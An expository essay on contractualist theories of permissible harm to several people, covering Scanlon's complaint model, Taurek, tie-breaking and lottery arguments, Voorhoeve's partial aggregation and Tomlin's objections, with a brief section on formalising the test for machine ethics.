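# Contractualist accounts of permissible harm to several people, and their formalisation for machine ethics

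## What contractualism asks when an act harms several people

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong on which people should act only in ways they can justify to each person affected. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the theory its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). One of his examples shows the kind of choice it has to settle. A piece of equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. The station is broadcasting the World Cup final to millions of people. The only way to help Jones is to cut the transmission for fifteen minutes, which would make all the viewers miss part of the match.

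Many people agree that we should save Jones, as Suikkanen notes in *Contractualism*. Utilitarians, who judge an act by the total well-being it produces, have trouble agreeing, because with a large enough audience the lost enjoyment adds up to more than Jones's pain. Scanlon wanted a theory that explains why Jones comes first however many people are watching. Jones's case is easy for him, but the same reasoning is much harder to accept when the larger group would lose their sight or their limbs, and contractualists disagree about such cases.

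### Scanlon's test, step by step

On Scanlon's formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, an act is wrong if principles "that no one could reasonably reject" would disallow it. These are principles "for the general regulation of behaviour", and they must be a suitable basis for an "informed, unforced, general agreement". In a review of Scanlon's book, Thomas Nagel describes the parties to this imaginary agreement as reasonable people who want to reach it.

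Scanlon's test is whether people could reasonably reject a principle, whether or not they actually do. Some people think too little of their own interests and accept bad treatment without protest. If actual acceptance settled what is right, it would be right to mistreat them. On Scanlon's version it is still wrong, because they could reasonably reject a principle that allows the mistreatment.

To apply the formula to an act, we look for the principles that might govern acts of that sort in situations of that sort. Suikkanen uses two, a permitting rule and a forbidding rule. Such principles can have exceptions and can give way to other principles when they conflict. We hold the rest of morality fixed while comparing them, so a person may object that a new principle would undercut something another principle already entitles her to.

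The next step is to imagine that people in general have adopted the principle, and to work out what life would be like for those who live under it. Scanlon calls the positions of these people standpoints, and the features that make such a life less worth choosing are its burdens. Suikkanen gives the example of a practice that mildly amuses the person who engages in it and does the victim trivial harm on each occasion, but seriously harms anyone who suffers it repeatedly. A single instance seems unobjectionable, but if everybody may do it, some people will suffer it for years, and they have a serious objection to a rule that permits it. Under a rule that forbids it, nobody loses more than a little amusement. Scanlon does not object to adding up the small harms in this case, because they fall within one person's life.

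Philosophers disagree about how widely we should imagine people accepting a principle. Derek Parfit devised a rule that forbids violence unless some other people endorse violent rules, in which case its followers must kill as many people as they can. The rule would do no harm if everyone accepted it, but it would be disastrous in the actual world. Suikkanen therefore concludes that the comparison should assume less than universal acceptance, though philosophers have proposed several levels.

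Suikkanen (2005) explains in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* that we compare principles before knowing which particular person will end up in which position, so objections to a principle must rest on what anyone in a given position would have reason to want, not on particular people's aims and preferences. Scanlon calls such grounds generic reasons. His examples include avoiding bodily injury, being able to rely on other people's assurances, having control over one's own body, and having room for one's own projects, friends and family. Someone who enjoys danger therefore still has the ordinary objection to injury, and an unusual dislike of ambulances does not give anyone an objection to letting them through.

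A person can reasonably reject a principle when her objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to the alternatives. If a principle burdens one person but every alternative burdens somebody else more heavily, a reasonable person withdraws her objection when she sees this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers often call a person's objection a complaint when it is based on what an act or principle does to that person. One finds the strongest complaint against each principle and compares these complaints in pairs. Jones's complaint against a rule that would leave him in the transmitter room rests on the pain of the shocks, while the strongest complaint against a rule that requires rescue rests on missing fifteen minutes of football. The number of viewers does not change this comparison, because each additional viewer's complaint is no stronger than the first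 viewer's.

This procedure leaves a great deal to judgement. One may not object to a principle on the ground that it permits wrong acts, because the procedure is meant to establish which acts are wrong, and the argument would be circular. Critics suspect that moral opinions influence the procedure anyway. They point to Scanlon's Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad if one can do so at a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Deciding how large a sacrifice is still moderate requires weighing the plight of people in trouble against the intrusion into the lives of those who would often have to help, and the critics say that people do this by consulting the moral views they already held.

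Suikkanen's 2005 paper answers part of the charge. When somebody objects to a principle because it permits cruelty, the real objection is to the severe physical or psychological damage, which one can describe without moral words. This helps to identify the burdens, but it helps less in deciding how heavy each one is, and Nagel thinks that deciding what counts as reasonable grounds for rejection always requires a further value judgement. In *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), Scanlon writes that the main problem for his approach is the moral content that judgements about sufficient reasons may already have, and that he is still struggling with it.

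### Two restrictions on complaints

The verdict in Jones's case depends on which objections the viewers may raise. Parfit named two limits that Scanlon sets on these objections. *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* defines one of them, the individualist restriction, as the requirement that anyone who rejects a principle appeal only to its implications for herself or for other single people. The viewers therefore cannot combine their disappointments into one large complaint.

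Scanlon bases the restriction on the idea of justifying one's conduct to each person. If a woman asks why she must bear a grave burden, one can point to somebody who would otherwise bear a graver one. If the only answer is a sum of small benefits to different people, one has nobody to point to, since, as Scanlon puts it, "there is no individual who enjoys these benefits". He also thinks the restriction blocks the utilitarian verdict on Jones in the intuitively right way. Parfit disagreed. He thought the utilitarians' mistake was to ignore who gets the benefits, and he would have let the number of people affected count.

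The restriction does not make the parties selfish. If a viewer learns what is happening to Jones and is distressed by it, her distress is a burden in her own life and can ground a complaint, though usually a weaker one than his.

Under the impersonalist restriction, nobody may reject a principle on the ground that outcomes are good or bad apart from anyone's complaint. Scanlon accepts that outcomes can be good or bad in this way. He holds, for instance, that people have reason to prevent the pain of animals and that ignoring it is a moral fault. He defends the restriction on the ground that his theory covers what people owe to each other. The reasons that count within it therefore correspond to forms of concern for other individuals, and impersonal reasons by definition do not.

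Parfit suspected Scanlon of making his theory true by definition, because a theory that covers only the part of morality it fits would be trivially correct. Scanlon replies that people have different reasons for caring about different kinds of moral fault, and he takes this as evidence that wronging another person is a distinct subject. This reply defends treating that subject separately, but it does not settle whether an impersonal consideration can ever justify an act that somebody has a complaint against.

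### How Rawls and Gauthier differ

Two neighbouring theories also derive principles from an agreement, and they are easy to confuse with Scanlon's when turning any of the three into a decision procedure. John Rawls looks for the principles everyone would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they are or what their circumstances are. Each person pursues her own interest, but she has to care about everybody's position because she might turn out to occupy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Scanlon's parties know their own circumstances and take account of other people because they want to be able to justify themselves to them.

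In David Gauthier's theory, which descends from Thomas Hobbes's, self-interested agents bargain over mutually beneficial terms of cooperation. Each has reason to justify herself to the others only because this gets them to do what serves her interests. An injured person with nothing to offer therefore has little bargaining power. On Scanlon's test, her injury itself grounds her complaint, whatever she has to trade.

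The three theories also require different information. Rawls's method requires considering the prospects of a person who could be anyone, Gauthier's requires knowing what each party gains by cooperating, and Scanlon's test requires knowing how strong each person's complaint is.

### A scale of harms for comparing cases

Scanlon gives no numbers for the strength of complaints, and he denies that well-being is a single measure for weighing all of them. Numbers still make it much easier to see where rival views differ, so this section uses illustrative values of 100 for death, 60 for paralysis, 30 for a broken leg and 0.1 for a headache. These values are stipulated and do not come from any survey or medical index.

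The term c_i(a) denotes the strength of person i's complaint against option a. In the simplest cases, it equals the harm that i would suffer under a but avoid under another available option.

Suppose a clinic can either save Ann from paralysis (option a) or spare a thousand other patients a headache each (option b). Ann has no complaint against a, so c_Ann(a) = 0, while c_Ann(b) = 60. For each of the thousand, c_i(a) = 0.1 and c_i(b) = 0. The strongest complaint against treating Ann is therefore 0.1, and the strongest against treating the others is 60. On Scanlon's comparison, none of the thousand can reasonably reject a principle that requires the clinic to treat Ann. Adding up the complaints gives the opposite verdict, because they total 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 against treating Ann and only 60 against treating the others. The two totals would be equal if there were 600 patients with headaches.

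Comparing complaints one to one requires only the order of the harms. Paralysis is worse than a headache, and giving the headache a score of 5 would not change that comparison. The ratios between scores matter when one adds complaints together or discounts them for risk, and a result that depends on those ratios deserves less trust.

The scale leaves out several things that affect a complaint's strength on Scanlon's view. Parfit lists how badly off the person already is and whether she is responsible for somebody having to bear a burden. How a principle imposes a harm can also matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. If the burden were a broken leg, the scale would show 30 in both cases, but the victim of the racist principle also has a complaint about disrespect. In such cases,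 c_i(a) is larger than the harm alone.

One also has to specify the options. Scanlon compares principles, but c_i(a) can just as well apply to particular acts, and the version of the theory that compares acts directly is called act-contractualism. The two approaches can give different results. Suppose that each instance of the amusing practice described earlier harms its victim by 0.1 and that one person suffers it 300 times. Her complaint against any one of the acts is 0.1, but if the harms simply add up within her life, her complaint against the rule permitting them is 30, as strong as a complaint about a broken leg.

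### Why a designer might want the test in a machine

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, require that it take in information about its surroundings, make ethical judgements on its own, and act on them in complex and novel situations without human input at the time. It may be a robot or only software, and on their account it need not be conscious. A cash machine does not qualify, because its designers made it pay out the correct sum without representing honesty anywhere in it. A self-driving car would qualify, in a very simple way, if in an unavoidable crash it counted the pedestrians in each lane and swerved towards the smaller number to maximise total happiness.

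Counting people gives little guidance in many of the situations such machines will face. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn describes a care system whose elderly user has not moved for some time. The system must either wait or alert the relatives, and the user's privacy and independence conflict with her health and her family's concern. Whatever it does, somebody may want to know why. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) propose Scanlon's test for machines in shared homes, arguing that a decision's legitimacy depends partly on whether one can justify it to all the parties. A machine that compared complaints could give the relatives an explanation of the right form by telling them who would have had the stronger complaint under the alternative and what that complaint was. The explanation would be only as good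 as the values of c_i(a) it used, and Scanlon's theory provides no method for measuring them.

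## Comparing complaints one person at a time

Jones's accident is the best case for the view that we should compare complaints only one person at a time, and some of its details matter to the argument. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon describes equipment that has landed on Jones's arm and crushed his hand. The match has another hour to run, and his injury will not get any worse if the station waits until the end. The station therefore has to weigh up to an hour of severe pain for Jones against fifteen minutes of football for each viewer.

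Suppose that, on the scale where death scores 100 and a headache 0.1, the hour of shocks scores 20 and the missed football 0.01. The combined losses of 2,000 viewers then equal Jones's pain, and those of 100 million viewers come to 1,000,000, the same score as 10,000 deaths. Even if the missed football had a lower score, some audience would be large enough to justify leaving Jones where he is, as long as every viewer adds the same amount.

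The one-to-one comparison avoids this, because the hundred-millionth viewer loses no more than the first. The station can truthfully tell each viewer that she has lost far less than Jones would have suffered for her sake.

### The separateness of persons

Philosophers usually defend this way of comparing complaints by appealing to the idea that persons are separate. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka traces the widespread unease about adding people's claims together to Rawls's objection that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously, and to Nagel's proposal to compare people's claims in pairs.

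In *One-by-One*, Steuwer (2020) explains the idea with two families. In one, an only child has a painful disability, and treatment requires a move to the city, where she will lose her friends and the countryside she loves. Her parents may move if the treatment will help her more than the move will harm her. In the other family, the disabled child gets the benefit and a healthy sibling bears the losses. The parents cannot settle this case just by weighing the gain against the losses. Steuwer thinks they may plausibly move even if the sibling loses somewhat more than the disabled child gains.

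In 1963, David Gauthier gave a reason for treating the two families differently. When I weigh my own desires against each other, I care about my overall satisfaction. Treating different people's desires the same way means regarding them as parts of one system of desires, and there is no super-person who could have such a system. Steuwer points out that utilitarians know this and do not usually argue from the assumption that such a person exists. They can reply that a theory still needs some way to weigh one person's good against another's, and that adding is one.

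C. S. Lewis took the thought much further in *The Problem of Pain* (1940). He observed that when two people have equally intense toothaches, nobody has a toothache twice as intense. He inferred that the worst pain one person can suffer is all the suffering there can ever be in the universe. His premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. A dentist who could treat both patients would still have a reason to treat the second as well as the first.

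The separateness of persons is a good reason to doubt that gains to some people make up for losses to someone else in the way that my later gains can make up for my earlier losses. It does not by itself show that the number of people who face a given harm never matters, a claim that is much harder to believe when the harm on both sides is death.

### One life against five

Suppose the tide is rising around two rocks, with one stranger on the first and five on the second, and a rescuer in a boat has time to reach only one rock. She can reach either with little effort or risk, everyone left behind will drown, and nothing else distinguishes the people. She would be failing to save people rather than killing them, which many philosophers think makes a great moral difference.

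Each of the six has a complaint of 100 against being left to drown, so the lone man's complaint against saving the five is as strong as any complaint against saving him. Comparing single complaints therefore produces a tie, even with five thousand people on the second rock. Most people think the rescuer must save the five, and Scanlon agreed in 1998.

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek described a supply of medicine that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek thought that the one person, if he owned the medicine, would do no wrong by keeping it to save his own life. He then asked why anyone else should be obliged to prefer the five when the owner was not. Parfit answered that the owner may have a special permission to favour himself. Taurek also denied that five deaths are simply worse than one. He argued that the five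 deaths are worse for the five people, the single death is worse for the one person, and nobody suffers all five deaths.

Taurek recommended tossing a fair coin when a rescuer must choose between saving one stranger and saving five others. *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (Otsuka, 2000) sets out the argument for this: we treat the one and the many with equal concern and respect only if we give each person an equal and positive chance of survival. A rule of saving the greater number gives the lone man no chance.

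Other philosophers have started from the same tie and reached different conclusions. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a rescuer who saves the smaller number need not wrong anyone. Véronique Munoz-Dardé accepts this, but still thinks the rescuer ought to save the larger group, because that does the most good. On her view, the five have no complaint against a rescuer who saves the lone man, even though the rescuer ought to have saved them.

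### The tie-breaking argument

Frances Kamm and Scanlon tried to show, without combining different people's complaints, that one must save the greater number. Their argument is easiest to follow if A is at first alone on one rock and B alone on the other, and C then joins B.

The argument starts from the premise that equal complaints balance. A and B stand to lose the same amount, so neither complaint outweighs the other and the rescuer may save either person. Each complaint still affects what she should do, because if either person were absent, she would have to save the other.

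Now suppose C is on the rock with B. If the rescuer may still save A, she may do exactly what she could have done without C there. The other premise is that C can reasonably object to this, because C's life is worth as much as A's and B's, and a principle that gives their complaints a role should also give one to C's. Scanlon concluded that C could reasonably reject a principle permitting the rescuer to save A. B's complaint balances A's, and C's breaks the tie. If five people are on the second rock, one of their complaints balances the lone man's and four remain.

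This argument cannot be used against Jones, because no viewer's complaint ties with his and an additional viewer therefore has no tie to break. For the same reason, it cannot justify saving a large group from paralysis instead of one person from death, although Scanlon suggested separately that somewhat lesser harms may sometimes count.

Otsuka objected that C's complaint is decisive only in combination with B's. Taken alone, each of their complaints ties with A's. C's complaint breaks the tie only because B's already balances A's, and B's complaint depends on C's in the same way. The argument therefore relies on the difference B and C make together, which looks like the group complaint that the individualist restriction was meant to exclude.

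Rahul Kumar replied in *Contractualism on Saving the Many* (2001) that the complaints of A and B neutralise each other. C's complaint is then the only one left unanswered, and its strength does not depend on B's. But A is still on the rock, with as much to lose as before, so Steuwer says in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* that a balanced claim loses its power to settle what the rescuer must do but keeps some moral force.

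Steuwer also supports the claim that balancing differs from adding with a helpful comparison. We can find out which of two sets is larger by counting the members of each, or we can pair the members off and see which set has some left over, which requires no totals. I doubt that this fully answers Otsuka, though, because C is left over only if B has already been paired with A.

The disagreement is partly about what it means to compare complaints one by one. If each complaint must defeat every opposing complaint by its own strength, Otsuka is right and C's complaint fails this test. If it is enough for one person to have a complaint that nobody on the other side can match once the rest have been paired off, Kumar is right. In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) also finds that these arguments use different conceptions of pairwise comparison. In *Saving lives, moral theory, and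 the claims of individuals*, Otsuka (2006) still thought it surprisingly difficult to find sound theoretical support for the duty to save the greater number.

### Lotteries

The tie-breaking argument has another gap, even if C's objection is entirely C's own. C objects to making no difference, but C's presence could make a difference without requiring the rescuer to save the larger group. Steuwer points out that a lottery weighted by group size would achieve this, because C's arrival would raise the chance that C's group is saved.

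Jens Timmermann proposed a lottery of this kind in *The Individualist Lottery* (2004), without giving any weight to groups as such. The rescuer draws one of the six names at random, with equal chances. If she draws the lone man's name, she saves him. If she draws the name of someone on the other rock, she goes there for that person's sake and then saves the other four too, since she can do so without leaving anyone worse off. The lone man has a 1/6 chance of rescue, and each of the five has a 5/6 chance because they are all saved if any of their names is drawn.

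| Procedure | Lone man's chance of rescue | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Individualist lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 1.7 |

On average, the individualist lottery loses far fewer lives than the coin toss. With a thousand people on the second rock, the lone man's chance of rescue falls to one in 1,001. But if his name is drawn, the rescuer must leave the others to drown, which is still hard to accept. Defenders of saving the greater number can also question whether equal concern requires giving people chances at all, since the rescuer might show it by giving everyone's complaint the same weight in deciding where to go.

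If we provisionally measure a complaint by the chance of rescue a person loses, the one-to-one comparison favours Taurek's coin over Timmermann's individualist lottery. Let p be the chance that the rescuer saves the lone man. Compared with certain rescue, he loses a chance of 1 − p, and each of the five loses a chance of p. If death counts as a complaint of 100, the strongest complaint is 100 × max(p, 1 − p), which is smallest when p = 1/2, as with Taurek's coin. Under the individualist lottery, p is 1/6, so the lone man has a complaint of about 83 and each of the five has one of about 17.

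Someone who prefers the individualist lottery to the coin therefore needs a reason other than the strongest complaint, such as that each person's name should have an equal part in the decision. Philosophers also disagree about whether complaints should be measured by lost chances, since whoever drowns loses their life however good their odds were beforehand.

### A circle of preferences

Otsuka has a more general objection that does not depend on ties. He calls someone a numbers sceptic if she denies that we must save the greater number when their interests conflict with those of the smaller number. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, he first asks whether this denial is consistent with other claims the sceptic accepts. She agrees, for instance, that one must save A and B rather than A alone, since this is better for B and worse for nobody.

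Suppose that A, B and C are dying and that a drug can save any one of them. The rescuer then finds a herb that makes the drug strong enough to save any two. The sceptic will say that the rescuer must now save two people, and may choose which two, because saving A alone is plainly worse than saving A and someone else. If it then becomes impossible to save A together with either of the others, the sceptic has to say that the rescuer may once again save A alone, although she could still save both B and C. Otsuka thinks this is surprising but consistent, because the reason against saving A alone was that someone else could be saved with A, which is no longer possible.

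He thinks a different example is fatal. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and the sceptic has three pills. One pill would restore both arms to any of the first three people, and further pills would do them no good. The fourth person would regain one limb for each pill, up to three. The sceptic can divide the pills in four ways:

| Option | Pills to the group of three | Pills to the fourth person | Limbs restored in the group | Limbs restored to the fourth person |
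|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| ii | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| iii | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| iv | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Moving from option i to option ii takes two limbs from one person to give one limb to another. The person who loses two has the stronger complaint, so the sceptic prefers i to ii. For the same reason she prefers ii to iii and iii to iv. But when she compares i with iv directly, the fourth person would lose three limbs under i, and nobody would lose more than two under iv, so she must prefer iv to i. Her preferences therefore run in a circle, and whichever option she picks, she prefers another.

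Otsuka notes that this also threatens Scanlon's earlier view. Its tie-breaker does not apply, because none of the comparisons is a tie.

She could avoid the circle by comparing all four options together, instead of two at a time, and measuring each person's complaint against the best that person could have had. The strongest complaint is then three limbs under option i and two under each of the others. This rules out option i, even though it restores six limbs and is the only option on which every pill does as much good as it can. Option iv remains acceptable, although it restores only three limbs, all to the same person. This seems to me a serious objection to ignoring how many people benefit.

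### Scanlon's later view

Scanlon has since given up the strict comparison. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) accepts Otsuka's objection to his tie-breaking argument and says it was a mistake to bar adding across persons altogether. He had thought the problem with one against five was that his theory gave an answer most people reject. He now thinks the more basic problem was that he compared each person's complaint with only the single strongest reason on the other side, when a principle has to be justifiable in a way that takes everyone's reasons into account.

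In his new argument, Scanlon first considers whether the lone man can reasonably reject a principle that permits the rescuer to save the five. The lone man has to take account of what each of the five would lose, so all five of their reasons bear on his decision. Scanlon thinks there is nothing mysterious about several reasons adding up for one person. A father deciding whether to stay late at work may have sufficient reason to go home because his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to hear her practise, even if neither reason would be enough alone. In the same way, the lone man's reason to be saved balances that of one of the five, and the reasons of the other four make it unreasonable for him to reject the principle, so the rescuer may save the five.

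It is harder to show that she must. Suppose four people, W, X, Y and Z, are on one rock and three people, A, B and C, are on the other. W wants to reject a principle that permits saving the three. W cannot add the losses of X, Y and Z to her complaint, because those losses are not hers. But W's objection must be weighed against the losses of A, B and C, and it seems bound to fail if it is weighed against them on its own.

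Scanlon's solution is to consider everything that would follow from rejecting the principle. A, B and C would drown, but X, Y and Z would live. The reasons of X, Y and Z balance those of A, B and C, which leaves W's reason unopposed. X, Y and Z can each make the same argument, so the rescuer would wrong all four by going to the smaller group.

This keeps part of the individualist restriction. A complaint must still belong to an individual, and the presence of X, Y and Z does not make drowning worse for W. But whether W's complaint succeeds now depends explicitly on how many other people are on the rock. Otsuka had noticed this dependence in the original argument and objected that it breached the restriction. Scanlon accepts the dependence and concludes that he had made the restriction too strict. The argument so far covers only cases in which everyone has the same thing at stake.

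Once Scanlon gives up the ban, he also needs a new explanation of why the station should rescue Jones. He points out that the station has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and that some may have paid for it. These expectations normally count, and so does the number of people who hold them. If the station has to switch off the transmitter for routine maintenance, it should do so when few people are watching. But Jones's pain is sufficient reason to disappoint any viewer's expectation, and Scanlon thinks this removes the obligation to each of them, so there are no obligations left to add up.

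Scanlon extends this to viewers who have been promised nothing. He suggests that when we decide whether to relieve someone's great pain, we do not have to consider a stranger's momentary enjoyment at all. This is plausible in the football case, but he admits that it is broadly a moral judgement, that relying on it weakens his theory's explanatory power, and that he has no general account of when one person's reason is relevant to a decision about another.

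## Adding up only complaints of comparable strength

Many people would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. Many also think a rescuer should let one person die if that would prevent enough cases of paralysis. It is hard to justify both judgements with one method. A rescuer who compares complaints one at a time will save the dying person in both cases. If she adds up all the complaints, she will let him die in both cases once the other group is large enough.

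Partial aggregation, also called limited aggregation or the relevance view, is an attempt to keep both judgements by adding up only complaints strong enough to compare with the strongest competing one. Scanlon suggested it in *What We Owe to Each Other*, writing that numbers matter if a lesser harm is "serious enough to be morally 'relevant'" to a greater one. If it is not, he thought, we should always prevent the greater harm. Tomlin (2017) remarks in *On Limited Aggregation* that Scanlon faces a challenge in fitting this position into his own theory.

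### Voorhoeve's procedure

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed an influential version that he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. He speaks of people's claims to be helped, and in these rescue cases a person's claim corresponds to her complaint against being left without help. His principle works as a procedure with five steps:

1. Find everyone whose well-being is at stake. Each of them has a claim.
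2. Work out which claims compete, meaning that the rescuer cannot satisfy them together.
3. Measure each claim by how much help would improve the person's well-being and how badly off she would be without it.
4. Set aside any claim that is too weak relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. Add up the claims that remain and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

The fourth step separates this from ordinary adding. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, explains that the life disables the headache as a reason instead of outweighing it. Curing a headache therefore gives the rescuer no reason to let somebody die, and neither does curing a million. If the life only outweighed each headache, each would keep some weight, and enough of them together would outweigh the life.

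Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by asking whether a person could permissibly prevent his own harm instead of a stranger's. Suppose P is about to become paralysed, a stranger has a terminal illness, and P can prevent only one of these harms. It would be admirable of P to save the stranger, but he may save himself, so paralysis is relevant to death. If P were facing only a headache, he would have to save the stranger, so headaches are irrelevant to death. In *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve likewise concludes that losing an arm is relevant to death and that a sore throat is not.

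The test's rationale should appeal to contractualists. Someone with a headache who favours herself as much as morality allows must still agree that the dying person comes first. Everyone can then permissibly support only one choice, and the rescuer respects that unanimity by saving the dying person. But someone facing paralysis may permissibly put herself first, and so may the dying person. Comparing them one to one doesn't resolve their conflict, and Voorhoeve thinks the rescuer may then settle it by doing the most good.

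Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that Voorhoeve's test creates a spurious link between egoism and adding up harms. The more a person may favour herself over a stranger, the more kinds of harm pass the test, so anyone who thinks morality permits a lot of self-preference must also accept a lot of aggregation. Kamm's position shows that one can accept the first without the second. She accepts that a person may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, but she has also written that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia cannot outweigh one death. Voorhoeve finds this absurd as guidance for a health service. Kamm's position is still consistent, and Voorhoeve's test rules it out only if one already agrees that permissible self-preference should set the threshold for aggregation.

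Some evidence suggests that many people hold both judgements. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a European philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a young adult's life but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought that neither could, and 4% thought that both could. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the topic were probably overrepresented.

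He also points to Oregon in 1990, where officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, the US public health programme for poor people. They recommended capping teeth ahead of treating life-threatening appendicitis because it was more cost-effective, and the public was outraged. That reaction counts against adding up every benefit, but someone who rejects all aggregation would have been just as angry.

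Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems routinely spend money on minor ailments when it could save lives, and that few people complain. Voorhoeve answers that an untreated cold sometimes becomes a dangerous lung infection, which gives a few people strong claims. Citizens may also be willing to pay more for a service that treats minor ailments, in which case the treatment takes nothing from dying patients.

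### Three choices that run in a circle

Two constructed examples show how the procedure works on the harm scale, where death scores 100, paralysis 60 and a broken leg 30. Suppose a complaint counts only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest complaint it competes with. Paralysis then counts against death, and a broken leg counts against paralysis but not against death. The scores and the threshold are both stipulations.

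| Choice | Relevant totals | What the rescuer should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Two paralyses or one death | 120 against 100 | The paralyses |
| Five broken legs or two paralyses | 150 against 120 | The broken legs |
| One death or five broken legs | 100 against 0 | The death |

Each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. The results would be the same if a broken leg scored anything from 30 to just under 50. Otsuka's pill example produced a similar circle for people who ignore numbers altogether.

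If all three options are available, Voorhoeve compares each complaint with the strongest one competing with it. The broken legs don't count because they are too minor compared with the death, and the rescuer should prevent the two paralyses, whose complaints total 120 against 100 for the death. If nobody could save the dying person, she should prevent the broken legs instead. Alastair Norcross, Parfit and John Halstead all found this troubling. The rescuer would have to find out whether she could save the dying person, although she is not going to save him either way.

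Voorhoeve replies with an example about a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker for several months, because taking them in would be generous but not required. Then an old friend asks to stay, as you promised years ago that he could. You may no longer keep the room empty just to avoid the inconvenience, but you may turn your friend away in order to take in the asylum seeker. You therefore need to know whether your friend has asked, even if you are never going to let him stay.

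The example shows that an option nobody chooses can reasonably affect which of the others is permissible. It is less clear that a dying stranger's complaint works the same way as a promise. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems caused by these cycles. Mann also rejects Voorhoeve's way of handling three options. She thinks a complaint can be a reason to choose one option over a particular alternative without being a reason to choose it overall. This explains the cycles, but the rescuer still needs a rule for choosing when every option loses to another. Mann proposes one that takes into account more than which option wins each pair.

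### A reversal with only two options

The second constructed example has only two options. A rescuer who can prevent either five broken legs or two paralyses should prevent the broken legs, because those complaints total 150 and the paralyses total 120. If each group also includes one dying person, every complaint competes with a death, and the broken legs are too weak to count. The group with the broken legs then has a relevant total of 100 and the group with the paralyses has 220, so the rescuer should help the group with the paralyses instead.

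Whichever group she helps, she will save only one of the two dying people. Their complaints are equally strong, but their presence changes which of the other people she should help. Adding up all the complaints would still favour the original choice, by 250 to 220.

### Tomlin's mixed groups

Tomlin pointed out that philosophers had tested the view mainly on groups whose members all face the same harm. In mixed groups, the fourth step of Voorhoeve's procedure is ambiguous. The rescuer could compare each complaint with the strongest opposing complaint, which Tomlin calls Anchor by Competition, or with the strongest complaint on either side, which he calls Anchor by Strength. Both readings produce the reversal above, because that case has a death on each side. Tomlin designed cases in which the readings differ, and he thinks these cases refute both.

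His cases use severe impairments, which are relevant to death, and mild impairments, which are relevant to severe ones but not to death. He objects to Anchor by Competition with a case in which one person faces death on one side and ten people face severe impairment on the other. The ten win narrowly. One person facing mild impairment then joins the dying person, and a billion people facing the same impairment join the ten. The newcomer's complaint counts because it competes with nothing worse than severe impairments, while the billion complaints are excluded because they compete with a death. The newcomer can therefore tip the decision towards the dying person.

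The harm scale gives the same result. Two paralyses outweigh one death by 120 to 100, but if we add one broken leg to the death and a billion broken legs to the paralyses, the death's side outweighs the other by 130 to 120. Tomlin says this violates Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, the principle that equally strong claims should have equal weight in deciding whom to save.

Tomlin's case against Anchor by Strength involves a lifeboat crew who can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. An ethics adviser tells them by radio to go to the hundred. The crew then discover that someone in that group is also dying, and they become more determined to get there, but the adviser tells them to turn round. The dying person's complaint has made the hundred mild complaints irrelevant, and the ten severe impairments outweigh one death. Similarly, on the harm scale,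 five broken legs outweigh two paralyses by 150 to 120, but if a dying person joins the group with broken legs, that group loses by 100 to 120. These reversals violate his Principle of Addition, on which adding a claim to a group cannot make saving that group less choice-worthy.

Kamm and Voorhoeve often defend partial aggregation by arguing that it would be disrespectful to let someone die for the sake of trivial benefits to others. This argument does not help the lifeboat crew, because they are turning away from the dying person as well as from the hundred.

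Tomlin also tried more complicated rules. Under one, a complaint counts if it passes the competition test or is at least as strong as another complaint that counts. Suppose a rescuer must choose between one dying person and a huge crowd facing mild impairment, and rightly chooses the dying person. If one more person facing mild impairment joins the dying person's side, the newcomer's complaint counts against the crowd's equal complaints. All of the crowd's complaints then count too, so the dying person can lose his rescue because someone with a minor complaint joined his side. Tomlin fears that no rule can satisfy both of his principles. If different complaints have different standards of comparison, equal complaints can get unequal weight, and if they all have the same standard, a new strong complaint can stop others on its own side from counting.

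### Horton's dilemma

One response is for the rescuer to match complaints against each other in turn, as in what Van Gils calls sequential claims-matching, instead of sorting them in advance. At each match, the rescuer asks only whether those complaints are relevant to each other. This is known as local relevance, whereas with global relevance the rescuer settles whether a kind of complaint counts for the decision as a whole.

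Under local relevance, the lifeboat stays on course, because the minor complaints can make up the difference between one death and the severe impairments. Local relevance also removes the reversal, because the two deaths match each other and the five broken legs then outweigh the two paralyses, as they did before.

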